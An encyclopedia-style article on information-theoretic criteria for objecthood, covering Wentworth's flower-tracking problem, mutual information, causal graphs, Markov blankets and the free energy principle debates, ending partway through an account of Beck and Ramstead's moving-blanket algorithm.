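# Information-theoretic criteria for objecthood: Markov blankets, redundancy and causal boundaries

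## The problem of picking out one flower among its particles

Information-theoretic criteria for objecthood are rules for finding objects in a low-level description of the world that mentions none. Such a description lists only the smallest things in a model, for instance the position and velocity of every particle, and the laws by which they change. It does not mention flowers, cups or waves, although people recognise and refer to them easily. The criteria define objects by which low-level variables carry information about which others, and which variables affect which others. Researchers disagree about whether this method picks out the objects that people talk about, too many objects, or different ones.

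John Wentworth's *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) turns the problem into a programming task. A simulation of a garden follows every molecule. A user draws a boundary by hand around one flower at time zero, and a piece of code must then keep track of that flower. At any later time, the code should be able to compute a box that encloses the flower, render a picture of it without the background, and list the particles it now contains. By then, most of the flower's original molecules will have been replaced. The flower will also move, bloom and wilt, and others nearby may look much the same. If the flower has died and rotted away, the code may return an error. Otherwise, its answers should roughly match what a person means by "this flower".

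Much simpler worlds raise the same problem. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a glider is a small pattern that crosses the grid although no cell moves. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, treats identifying gliders as a stand-in for identifying a strawberry within a model of quantum field theory.

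### Six definitions that fail

Defining the flower by its molecules, its place or its look soon fails. The plant takes up and loses water, so many of the molecules inside the outline at time zero eventually end up elsewhere in the garden. If the flower is whatever occupies the original place, the code loses it as soon as it moves. A definition by look, as in a rendered image, fails because the flower changes when it blooms and the one next to it may look the same.

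Another candidate is to treat the flower as an instance of a recurring pattern, which a clustering algorithm could find in the data. Wentworth's counterexample is a garden with only one flower, where the pattern does not recur. People can also pick out odd things that resemble nothing they have seen before. This counterexample is less decisive than the others. A commenter on the post replied that the brain probably works with recurring patterns and handles novelty by combining them, so someone who knows rubber and wine glasses will recognise a rubber wine glass at first sight. Even so, a pattern common to all flowers does not distinguish this flower from its neighbours, which the task requires.

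Definitions based on physics and biology also fail. One defines the flower as the dense region continuous in space and time with the region inside the outline. This fails if the flower is dunked in a bucket of water, because the water is also dense and touches every petal. The most elaborate definition on the list includes everything inside cell membranes that also enclose DNA close to the flower's consensus sequence, plus anything within a few microns of those membranes. Wentworth's counterexample is expansion microscopy, in which biologists physically swell a specimen to see finer detail. The cells may burst, but it is still the same flower. The definition also cannot distinguish between clones, which share their DNA, and it does not apply to non-living objects such as cups.

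All six definitions pick out roughly the same particles at time zero and differ only later, so the flower's initial outline is not enough to choose among them. Wentworth's own proposal is to draw the boundary where as little information as possible about the inside matters far away. This is an attempt to base the choice on something in the particles themselves.

Software can follow an object through a video, but this does not show that engineers have already solved the problem, as one commenter said they had. The builders of a tracker judge it against what people label as the same flower. The garden task requires an explanation of what makes that label right, and a definition that would still apply if the simulator's low-level physics changed from classical to quantum.

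### Marking out, uniqueness and reference

Picking out one flower among its particles involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the world itself contains a boundary around the flower, whether it contains exactly one, and which boundary a speaker means. People call answers to all three "objective", but the word means something different in each case.

*Drawing Boundaries* (Smith, 2019) calls a boundary "fiat" if it comes from human demarcation and "bona fide" if a real physical discontinuity constitutes it. The border of Wyoming is fiat, while the skin of an apple appears bona fide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) questions even the apple example, because on closer inspection the apple is a swarm of subatomic particles and tracing its surface resembles connecting dots. For information-theoretic criteria, a boundary is objective if it follows from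 the low-level description and a general rule, without depending on anyone's interests or vocabulary.

A particular cubic metre of air above the flower bed seems to have no boundary of this sort. Five minutes later, we could equally well identify it with the air in the same place, the same molecules, or the volume that the wind has carried off. A fiat object can still be real, though. Gottlob Frege, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, held that the North Sea is objective even though people chose arbitrarily which part of the earth's water to call by that name. Their choice determines where the sea ends but doesn't affect whether the water exists.

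A rule picks out a unique object if exactly one boundary satisfies it. The number of boundaries that satisfy a rule is objective if the world and the rule together determine it, but there is no reason to expect that number to be one. A petal is an object by ordinary human standards, and it is part of the flower. In the discussion under *Pointing to a Flower*, somebody proposed the flower minus cell number 13,749,788,206, which nobody would normally think of but a person could keep track of. When a bacterium divides, either daughter could be considered the original. So a rule might be independent of human interests and still be satisfied by many boundaries.

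The question of reference is what speakers mean by a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries describes one account of vagueness on which "Mount Everest" could name any of many parcels of land, each with a precise border, and linguistic practice has never selected one of them. If there were an objective answer, people's usage, history and dealings with the mountain would have to settle which parcel they mean. W. V. Quine's worry that a word spoken at the sight of a rabbit might just as well mean the rabbit's undetached parts is also about reference. Speakers can even refer to things that nothing in the world marks out, such as the north half of a flower.

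In the garden, the user's outline helps pick out the flower. It rules out the single petal and the whole flower bed, but not the collection of molecules or the fixed region of space, which fill the same outline at time zero. Code that passed the test would therefore show that the world plus a rough human gesture is enough to track a flower, but not that the world alone is enough to pick it out.

### Measuring information

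A rule of the right kind needs a measure of how much one part of the garden has to do with another. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, build up the standard measure from coins. A random variable is a quantity that takes its possible values with certain probabilities: the face of a coin, say, or whether a given spot in the garden holds a water molecule. Its entropy, in bits, is the uncertainty about it:

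H(X) = sum over all values x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which corresponds to the single yes-or-no question that reveals its state. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Now take two linked coins. Each is fair on its own, but they land alike 80% of the time: both heads with probability 0.4, both tails with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches with probability 0.1. Someone who sees the second coin is still unsure of the first, but the uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72 bits (the tutorial prints 0.73). The drop of 0.28 bits is the mutual information between the coins:

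I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so each coin carries the same amount of information about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It also detects nonlinear relations that a correlation coefficient can miss, but it does not identify the mechanism behind a relation. For continuous quantities, such as a particle's position, analysts often sort the values into bins before calculating mutual information. Timme and Lapish warn that the analyst's choice of bins can change the result.

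Most of the criteria depend on how the mutual information between two variables changes once a third is known. Suppose three fair coins, X, Y and Z, always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit of information. But once you have seen Z, you learn nothing more about Y by looking at X, so the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is 0 bits. X and Y are then said to be conditionally independent given Z, or Z is said to screen X off from Y.

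The surface can screen off the inside of the flower from the air even when copying is imperfect. Suppose some detail inside the flower is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the surface copies that detail with a 10% chance of error, and the air copies the surface with the same chance of error. The inside and the air then share about 0.32 bits of information. Given the state of the surface, they share none, because the air gets information about the inside only through the surface.

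Conditioning can also create a dependence. Suppose someone tosses two independent coins and sets a third to heads if at least one of them shows heads, and to tails otherwise. The first two coins share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits given the third. For example, if the third shows heads and the first shows tails, the second must be heads.

### Observing and intervening

The chain from inside to surface to air is a small causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If such a graph has no loops and omits no common causes, it is usually assumed to satisfy the Markov condition, under which the direct causes of a variable screen it off from every other variable except its direct and indirect effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains.

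Inferring the causal arrows from the statistics is harder. The chain from inside to surface to air produces the same independences as the reversed chain, or as a surface that causes changes on both sides. Telling these apart requires an experiment or further assumptions, such as which variable comes earlier in time. The independences also depend on the choice of variables. A common cause may screen off its two effects from each other, but it generally won't if it is recorded only as "high" or "low".

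The arrows represent what would happen under interventions. Observing a variable means finding out its value while its usual causes operate, whereas intervening on it means setting its value by a process that overrides those causes and leaves the rest of the system to run as before. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but forcing the mercury down does not cause a storm.

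The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models gives a numerical example in which a woman called Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. She eats a banana with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on other days. The deficiency also causes migraines, which she gets with the same two probabilities, but bananas have no effect on migraines. If we observe her eating a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, and if we observe her not eating one, it is about 0.12. If a coin toss decides whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 in either case. The two variables therefore share information when nobody intervenes, even though changing one has no effect on the other.

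The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process that need not involve human action. A hailstone that knocks a petal aside could qualify.

The distinction between correlation and causal influence helps to pick out objects. Two tulips may open at the same hour because the same sun warms them both, but bending one doesn't move the other. Bending the lower half of a stem, however, also moves the upper half.

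Three families of criteria build on these tools. Under screening criteria, a set of variables counts as an object if a boundary around it, called a Markov blanket, screens off the inside from everything outside. Under redundancy criteria, something counts as an object if many separate parts of the world carry the same information about it. Under causal-cohesion criteria, a collection of parts counts as one object if acting on one part affects the others more than it affects the surroundings.

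## Markov blankets and why a system has so many

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a chosen set off from all the others. Call the chosen set the inside, and call everything that belongs neither to the inside nor to the blanket the outside. The definition is then:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The equation must hold for every state of the blanket that can occur, which is equivalent to I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. In the chain from the inside of a flower to its surface to the air, the surface is a blanket for the inside.

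If you move a variable from the outside into a Markov blanket, the enlarged blanket still screens off the inside from whatever remains outside. A single variable can therefore have many blankets, as Clark points out in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. A Markov boundary is a minimal blanket, meaning that it no longer screens off the inside if you remove any variable from it. Many authors use "Markov blanket" to mean only this minimal set.

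### Reading a blanket off a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 in his work on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows and no loops, together with the probabilities of each variable given its parents. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows lead directly to it, and its children are the variables its own arrows lead to. A variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents always form a blanket for it, so this blanket can be found from the graph without any calculation.

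Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, work through a version of Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement sets off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The arrows are:

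burglar, cat → movement
movement, surge → alarm
alarm → Gloria's call
alarm, tinnitus → John's call

The blanket for movement consists of the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the surge (the alarm's other parent). If you know these four, the phone calls and John's tinnitus provide no further information about whether anything moved. The blanket for John's call contains only the alarm and the tinnitus.

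Surges are independent of movement, but a blanket that includes the alarm must include the surge too, because once you know that the alarm sounded, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The alarm is like the coin set to heads whenever at least one of two independent coins shows heads.

A blanket for several variables consists of the parents, children and children's other parents of each one, excluding the variables themselves. This set is always a blanket, but not always the smallest. If the cat were too light to trigger the motion sensor, its arrow would make no difference, and you could drop the cat from the blanket for movement.

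### When the smallest blanket is unique

Pearl showed that a given variable has exactly one Markov boundary if the probability distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Two variables, A and B, are enough to show why. Suppose that A alone screens off a target T from B, and that B alone screens off T from A. Then for any values a and b that can occur together:

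p(T | a) = p(T | a, b) = p(T | b)

If every a can occur with every b, you can change a while holding b fixed. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side does too. The probability of T is therefore the same for every value of A and, by the same argument, for every value of B. Neither variable carries any information about T, so the true boundary is empty. Applied to sets of variables, the same reasoning shows that the variables common to any two blankets also form a blanket. Two different boundaries would then share a smaller blanket, so they could not both be minimal.

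The argument fails if B is a copy of A. Only matching pairs of values can occur, so you cannot vary a while holding b fixed. Either variable alone screens off the target, so {A} and {B} are each Markov boundaries. If a target depends on ten independent variables and each of them has one copy, the target has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 Markov boundaries.

Ordinary objects contain a lot of this duplication. If you know the shape of a rigid cup, the positions of any three points on it that don't lie in a line determine the positions of all the others. If something depends only on where the cup is, any of these many triples screens it off from the rest of the cup.

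When copies are imperfect, the Markov boundary is formally unique but can still be hard to identify from data. Suppose A is a fair coin, T matches A 90% of the time, and B independently matches A 99.9% of the time. Every combination of values can now occur, and {A} is the only Markov boundary of T. But once you know B, learning A gives you only about 0.0025 more bits of information about T, so an analyst with a modest amount of data could easily mistake {B} for the boundary.

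### Every inside has a blanket

Pearl's result identifies the blanket of an inside that somebody has already chosen. Neither the result nor the definition of a blanket helps to choose the inside, because every set of variables has a blanket. In the worst case, the blanket consists of all the remaining variables, which leaves nothing outside for the inside to share information with. In the alarm network, for example, if the inside consists of movement and the alarm, the rule puts the other six variables in the blanket.

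Sets of variables that nobody would call objects often have smaller blankets. If the inside is the cat and John's call, the blanket is the burglar, movement, the alarm and the tinnitus, and the surge and Gloria's call remain outside. In an earlier version of their article, Bruineberg and colleagues label one variable in a 20-variable network as internal, then a different one, and get a different blanket each time. They conclude that a blanket does not define what is inside and what is outside, because you have to choose the inside before you can find the blanket. Any of the 1,048,575 non-empty sets of those 20 variables could serve as the inside.

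Blankets in space look more like the surfaces of objects, but arbitrary regions have them too. In a grid where each cell interacts directly only with the four cells that share a side with it, the cells that border a region screen it off from the rest of the grid. A single cell has a blanket of four cells, and a three-by-three block has a blanket of twelve. If the grid represents a room with a cup in it, the cup's blanket is the air and the bit of table that touch it. Half of the cup plus a patch of air beside it also has a blanket, which runs partly through the china. Both blankets satisfy the equation exactly. The same two sets of cells would still be blankets if the cup were removed, because they depend only on which cells interact with which.

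The Game of Life has the same problem. A cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. Suppose each cell starts on or off at random, independently of the others, and the inside is the whole history of a fixed block of cells. The cells next to the block are its children at the following step, and their other parents lie up to one cell further out, so the graph rule gives a blanket two cells wide around the block. The blanket is the same whether a glider crosses the block or the block stays empty.

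A well-known 2013 simulation by the neuroscientist Karl Friston seems at first to do better. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, a "primordial soup" of particles in a viscous fluid exert short-range forces on one another and gather into a blob. Friston tabulated which particles affected which electrochemically, used a clustering method to find the eight most densely coupled, and stipulated that these were the internal states. He then used the graph rule to find their blanket, whose particles formed a ring around the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane.

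Bruineberg and colleagues find the ring unsurprising. When forces act only at short range and particles are densely packed, the particles that directly affect a cluster will mostly be the ones around it. They also object that the table left out the Newtonian forces in the simulation, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as coupled would have produced a very different table. The clustering step matters more for objecthood. It selected a group of particles by how strongly they affected one another, before anyone looked for a blanket. Eight particles scattered through the soup would also have had a blanket, so if the simulation found an object, it was because of the dense coupling.

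### How blankets depend on the choice of variables

Blankets also change when someone describes the same situation with different variables. Let X and Y be two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with variances 4 and 1. They could be the positions of two beads that jiggle separately on parallel wires. Since they share no information, nothing needs to screen one off from the other. Now describe the beads by the sum S = X + Y, which is twice the position of their midpoint, and the difference D = X − Y, which is the gap between them. No information is lost, because X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2. But the new variables are dependent:

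variance of S = variance of D = 4 + 1 = 5
covariance of S and D = 4 − 1 = 3
correlation = 3/5 = 0.6
I(S;D) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.32 bits

The beads behave identically in both descriptions, but one description contains two unrelated variables and the other contains two variables that share about a third of a bit of information.

A change of variables can also remove Markov boundaries, because any set of jointly Gaussian variables can be rewritten as independent ones. Take, for example, a row of weights joined by springs and jostled by heat. If you describe the row by the positions of the weights, each weight's nearest neighbours screen it off from the rest. Physicists also describe such a row by its normal modes, which are patterns of vibration that spread across the whole row. At a steady temperature the modes are independent, so each one's Markov boundary is empty, even though the row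 itself is the same.

There are good reasons to prefer positions to modes, because forces act locally in space and a person can grab a single weight but would struggle to grab a mode. But these reasons come from physics and from what people can do, so relying on them adds something to the definition of a Markov blanket.

A system's Markov blanket also depends on how much detail the graph includes. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. In their simple network, a doctor's hammer and a motor command from the patient's brain both have arrows to the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the motor command is the inside, the hammer belongs to its blanket, because it is the other parent of the spinal neurons. This is odd if the blanket is supposed to mark where the patient ends. A critic could reply that the network is too crude, since the hammer strikes a tendon,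 which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Once the graph includes these steps, the hammer is outside the blanket and the incoming nerve signal takes its place.

But there is no obvious point at which to stop adding steps. Michael Anderson, quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, observed that there is always some cause closer to the brain than where the world meets the retina or fingertip, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The available data may settle the level of detail. A researcher whose brain scans record only the combined activity of many neurons cannot model a network of single neurons, so they will find different blankets from a researcher who can.

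### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues wrote their article because many researchers had begun to treat Markov blankets as physical boundaries. This practice comes mainly from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by Friston and others, which holds that living things persist by minimising variational free energy. In this literature, the blanket separates an organism's internal states from the external states of its environment. It consists of sensory states, which the environment influences, and active states, through which the organism usually influences the environment. Researchers have used such blankets to define the boundaries of cells, minds, species and the biosphere.

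Bruineberg and colleagues propose two names to distinguish the uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model. Statisticians use it to identify which variables matter for estimating another one, and it doesn't imply a physical edge. A "Friston blanket" is a real boundary in the system that the model describes. They compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line on a map, which only helps people read the map, and a Friston blanket to a river on the map, which stands for something in the landscape. In their view, researchers have mistaken Pearl blankets for real boundaries.

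Bruineberg and colleagues find single papers that shift from using a Markov blanket as a statistical description to treating it as a physical boundary. In 2018, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket", which a statistician could accept. On the next page, they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving this boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In the second statement, the blanket is something that can break, like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point to a similar shift in a 2019 paper, where Maxwell Ramstead and others claimed that blankets result from a system's own dynamics, but later spoke of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*, nested among larger blankets that extend out into the universe.

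Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the equation alone does not show that blankets correspond to real boundaries, though they do not rule it out. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion must add a premise about how the model relates to the world, for instance that the world literally is a network of interacting variables, and the argument then depends mostly on that premise.

The journal published 35 commentaries alongside the article. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) begin their reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*, by asking whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets. Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, also starts by asking whether the two differ, then asks whether any one blanket is privileged.

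The argument for treating the two uses as the same is that both rest on one mathematical condition, the independence of inside and outside given the blanket. This is largely right, and the critics' earlier version described a Friston blanket as a particular interpretation of the statistical property. The uses do differ in some technical ways, since Pearl defined blankets on graphs without loops, whereas an organism and its environment keep influencing each other. But the disagreement would remain even if the mathematics were identical, because if the condition is the same for a cup and for half a cup plus some air, it cannot be what makes the cup's surface special.

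Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, defends the view that blankets are actual boundaries of systems. He argues that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and that answering this question requires a realist attitude to science. This gives the realist a better starting point than the equation alone, but it makes the blanket's reality depend on a division between system and environment that needs its own justification.

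Suppose a realist could show that the world is one enormous network of local interactions. There would then be a fact about where the blankets lie, whatever models people used. Another commentary grants this for the sake of argument but objects that there would be far too many real blankets, overlapping everywhere. This is especially a problem for Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues' suggestion that any system with a Markov blanket can be thought of as a rudimentary agent, since that would include the half cup with its patch of air.

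Not everyone regards the excess as a defect. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used blankets to argue that the mind ends at the sensory receptors and at the outgoing signals in the spinal cord. Clark replied that the Markov property doesn't pick out a unique or fixed boundary in living things, and that theorists stress different boundaries depending on what they want to explain. Several legitimate boundaries may be an acceptable answer in a debate about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, but code that has to return one flower needs a more selective criterion.

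Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to the sharp division and propose a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real features of the world. The map comparison supports their view. A contour line records which points on a hill are equally high, even though the line isn't physically there. A blanket can likewise be a modelling device and still record which variables are independent given which others. The comparison also shows why such facts are not enough to pick out objects, since a surveyor can draw a contour line at any height. Friston's equations of motion and a preference for parsimonious descriptions both narrow the choice among blankets by adding conditions that the definition lacks.

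## Physical things as blanketed systems, from fixed to moving boundaries

Friston defines a physical thing using the same division into internal, blanket and external states that he applies to organisms, and combines it with equations of motion. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) calls the internal and blanket states together a "particle", so a cell's membrane is part of the cell. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) presents this definition as a stipulation, which leaves open whether it fits the things people recognise.

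Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the dynamics as three coupled equations. With x for the inside, b for the blanket and y for the outside, they are:

dx/dt = f(x, b) + noise
db/dt = g(x, b, y) + noise
dy/dt = h(b, y) + noise

Each equation gives the rate at which one group of variables changes, and the three noise terms are independent. The outside is missing from the first equation and the inside is missing from the last, so each can affect the other only through the blanket. For instance, warmer surroundings heat a cell's interior only by heating its membrane.

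Many versions also split the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly affect, and active states, which the outside does not directly affect.

According to the free energy principle, the internal states of such a thing also behave as if they were inferring what is outside it. You could accept the account of what things are without accepting this further claim.

### Missing coupling and the long-run distribution

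The three equations describe which variables affect which, whereas a Markov blanket is defined by conditional independence. The lack of a direct coupling between the inside and the outside doesn't guarantee that the present state of the blanket screens one off from the other. This is a gap in Friston's 2013 argument that the states of distant systems must be conditionally independent if forces act only at short range.

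A small example shows why. Suppose the blanket drives both sides and neither side affects it:

dx/dt = −x + 2b + noise
db/dt = −b + noise
dy/dt = −y + 2b + noise

If you let the system run for long enough, the share of time it spends in each combination of values settles down. Physicists call this long-run distribution a steady state. Give the noise terms equal strength, chosen so that b has a long-run variance of 1. Then:

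variance of x = variance of y = 3
covariance of x and y = 2
covariance of b with either = 1

The correlation between inside and outside is 2/3, so they share about 0.42 bits of information. Once you know the present value of b, the variances fall to 3 − 1 = 2 and the covariance falls to 2 − 1 = 1. The remaining correlation is 1/2, so the inside and outside still share about 0.21 bits. Because x and y take time to respond to b, both depend on its earlier values, which its present value doesn't fully reveal.

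Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that a system can lack direct coupling between inside and outside without having a steady-state blanket, and can have a steady-state blanket despite direct coupling. Their first counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables have no direct effect on each other, and all the permitted links have the same strength. Given the present sensory and active values, the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15. In the second counterexample, the inside and outside weakly affect each other directly, but the parameters are balanced so that the two are exactly independent given the present state of the blanket.

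Such exact balances are unusual. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems whose variables affect one another only weakly. To a first approximation, the blanket screened off the inside. When they included the next-largest effects, a dependence remained, in proportion to:

(effect of sensory on outside × effect of sensory on inside) + (effect of active on outside × effect of active on inside)

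Each product describes a blanket variable that drives both sides, like b in the example above. They concluded that exact steady-state blankets appear only for particular parameter combinations.

One exception is a system in which any two variables affect each other equally strongly, such as a row of weights joined by springs at a steady temperature. Aguilera and colleagues object that living things lack this symmetry, since they continually exchange energy with their surroundings and affect those surroundings differently from how the surroundings affect them.

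A defender could argue that an approximate blanket is good enough if the couplings are weak, but the remaining dependence is then small mainly because the inside and outside are only weakly dependent even without conditioning on the blanket. In the three-variable example, reducing the coupling strength from 2 to 0.1 leaves a correlation of only 0.0025 between the inside and outside, given b. Without conditioning on b, their correlation is only about 0.005, so the blanket still removes only half of it.

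The free energy principle's claims about inference also needed an assumption about how the system moves through its possible states. Part of this motion can circulate without changing how often each state occurs, like water swirling in a bowl. Some versions of the theory assume that no such circulation links the external, internal and blanket states. Biehl and colleagues showed that this assumption, combined with the absence of direct couplings, makes the variables interact in a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. The sensory states then have no direct effect on the internal states, so it is doubtful that they should be called sensory.

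### A test on dividing chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, looked for blankets in a simulation with objects more lifelike than systems of linear equations. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface and react, and one uses up the other to make more of itself. At some settings, the chemicals form round spots that grow, divide, compete for the chemical they consume, and die.

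Pearson used software to outline each spot, then measured the average concentration of the self-producing chemical in its core and in a ring just outside it. He treated the net flow of each chemical across the outline as the blanket. Across 96,315 spots outlined in 500 snapshots of one long run, the core and ring concentrations shared about 0.11 bits of information. Given the flows, they shared about 0.19 bits, so conditioning on the supposed blanket made the inside and outside *more* dependent.

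According to Pearson, this happens because the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, which makes it a common effect of the inside and the outside, like the burglar alarm in Pearl's example. Once you know the flow, a higher concentration on one side implies a higher concentration on the other. When Pearson used the concentrations at the outline instead of the flows, the shared information fell to about 0.09 bits, still most of the original dependence.

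Pearson summarised the core and the ring as averages. This cannot have created the dependence between them, since averaging can only lose information about the two sides. He also reduced the boundary to two numbers, which is riskier because a complete record of the concentrations along the outline might have screened off more of the dependence.

He did find that a band of the surrounding chemicals, about as thick as a spot's radius, screened off the spot from what lay beyond it. Pearson notes that any field with short-range effects would do the same. The band also isn't where anyone would draw the spot's edge.

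### From present states to whole histories

Defenders of the free energy principle responded to the steady-state objections by changing what the blanket has to screen off. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted Aguilera and colleagues' calculations as correct, but conjectured that the theory would still hold if it described whole trajectories. In this version, the histories of the inside and the outside must be independent, given the history of the blanket. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* adopts the same condition.

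This solves the problem in the three-variable example. If you know every value b has taken, you know everything that x and y both respond to. The only other influences on them are their own independent noise terms, so the inside and outside share no further information. The histories also don't need to settle into a steady state, so the condition can apply to something short-lived.

But the three equations alone don't guarantee that it holds. Beck and Ramstead explain the independence by saying that, once you have observed the path of the blanket, you can treat it as a known force driving two separate systems. This would be right if someone intervened to move the blanket along that path. Merely observing the path is different, because what the blanket does can reveal how the two sides have affected it. Suppose the inside and outside both push on the same blanket variable:

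db/dt = −b + x + y + noise

If the noise is weak, the path of b is enough to estimate x + y at each moment. If you also know that x was high at some moment, you can infer that y was probably low then. So the inside and outside are dependent given the blanket's entire history, although neither directly affects the other.

The dependence disappears if the inside and outside never directly affect the same blanket variable and each blanket variable has its own independent noise. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states achieves this. In a material where particles affect only their nearest neighbours, the blanket would need an outer layer that the outside pushes on and an inner layer that the inside pushes on. A block of cells in the Game of Life needs a blanket two cells wide for the same reason.

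*The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a blanket of this kind. For almost every path the blanket could take, the joint probability of the paths inside and outside must be a product of two factors, one depending only on the inside and the other only on the outside.

The trajectory reply therefore works under a fairly mild extra condition, but it has two drawbacks. The present state of a cell's membrane may not screen off the cell's interior, so you may need to know the membrane's whole history. The reply also makes blankets more common, which is a problem for anyone who already thinks there are too many.

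### Flames, waves and things that wander

One way to reduce the number of candidates is to require a thing to keep the same parts. According to Beck and Ramstead, Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) requires the elements of a thing and its blanket to stay the same over time. This rules out an arbitrary cubic centimetre of a flowing river, because water molecules keep entering and leaving it.

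Unfortunately, it also rules out flames, waves and organisms, because none of them has a fixed list of parts. As a flame travels along a fuse, each bit of material starts outside the flame, becomes part of it and ends up outside again as ash. A water wave passes through water that mostly stays behind, and an animal replaces much of its matter during its life.

Beck and Ramstead argue that the requirement, which excludes the flame, is also too weak. Any stretch of the unburned fuse keeps the same parts and has a blanket, so it would count as a thing regardless of where the fuse was hot.

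They propose letting the blanket move. In their simplest example, a flame travels along a fuse, and its boundary is the point where the temperature equals the fuel's ignition temperature. This point moves along the fuse, so different material occupies it at each moment.

A moving boundary is easy to describe if you know in advance where it will go. You can treat each location at each moment as a separate variable and take the ones along the flame's future path as the inside. This also works for a ball that rolls at a constant speed. It fails for a bacterium that swims towards sugar if the sugar might be on the left or the right. If the inside includes only the left-hand path, it will contain nothing but water when the bacterium goes right, and if it includes both paths, it will always contain the bacterium but also a lot of water.

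A Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both possibilities for where the bacterium will go, so the same set of variables has to serve as the blanket in both. It therefore doesn't help to say that we don't know yet where the bacterium will go.

This objection is sound if a blanket has to be a fixed set of variables in the low-level causal graph. But a variable can be a function of many others. "The temperature of the bacterium's surface" is a valid variable, even though different molecules determine its value depending on where the bacterium is. A blanket built from such variables could follow the bacterium along either path, so the objection doesn't show that wandering things cannot have blankets.

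This solution creates two difficulties. To calculate the temperature of the bacterium's surface from a list of molecules, you must first find the bacterium, which the blanket was supposed to help you do. The new variables also don't automatically have causal arrows between them. To say that the surface carries inputs and outputs, you would need to show that changing a high-level variable corresponds to some change in the molecules beneath it. A useful method therefore has to work out at the same time where the thing is and how it behaves.

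### Finding a moving blanket

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm attempts this. It takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions and velocities of balls or the temperature at points along a fuse. It fits a model in which a few hidden variables, or latents, account for what all the elements do.

The model has three groups of latents, which summarise the inside, the blanket and the outside. From one time step to the next, they change according to linear equations:

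new inside = A₁ × inside + A₂ × blanket + constant + noise
new blanket = A₃ × inside + A₄ × blanket + A₅ × outside + constant + noise
new outside = A₆ × blanket + A₇ × outside + constant + noise

The algorithm estimates the matrices A₁ to A₇ from the data, but the modellers set the links between inside and outside to zero beforehand. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) shows the same structure as a single matrix with blocks of zeros in two corners.

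Every element also has one of three labels at each moment, inside, blanket or outside. The label determines which group of latents accounts for the element's measurements. If a point on the fuse has the label "inside", for example, the model predicts its temperature and fuel from the inside latents alone. Elements with the same label can play different roles. Burned and unburned fuse may both be outside the flame, although only the unburned fuse has fuel.

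Labels can change over time, so the object can move or exchange matter. An element cannot switch directly between "inside" and "outside" but must be labeled "blanket" in between. In the general version of the model, the state of the blanket affects how likely each switch is. Beck and Ramstead dropped this feature from the version they tested to make the calculations manageable.

The algorithm starts with provisional estimates. It finds the labels that best fit the current latents, then the latents that best fit those labels, and then updates the matrices and other parameters. It repeats this cycle to increase the evidence lower bound, a lower limit on the log probability of the data under the model.

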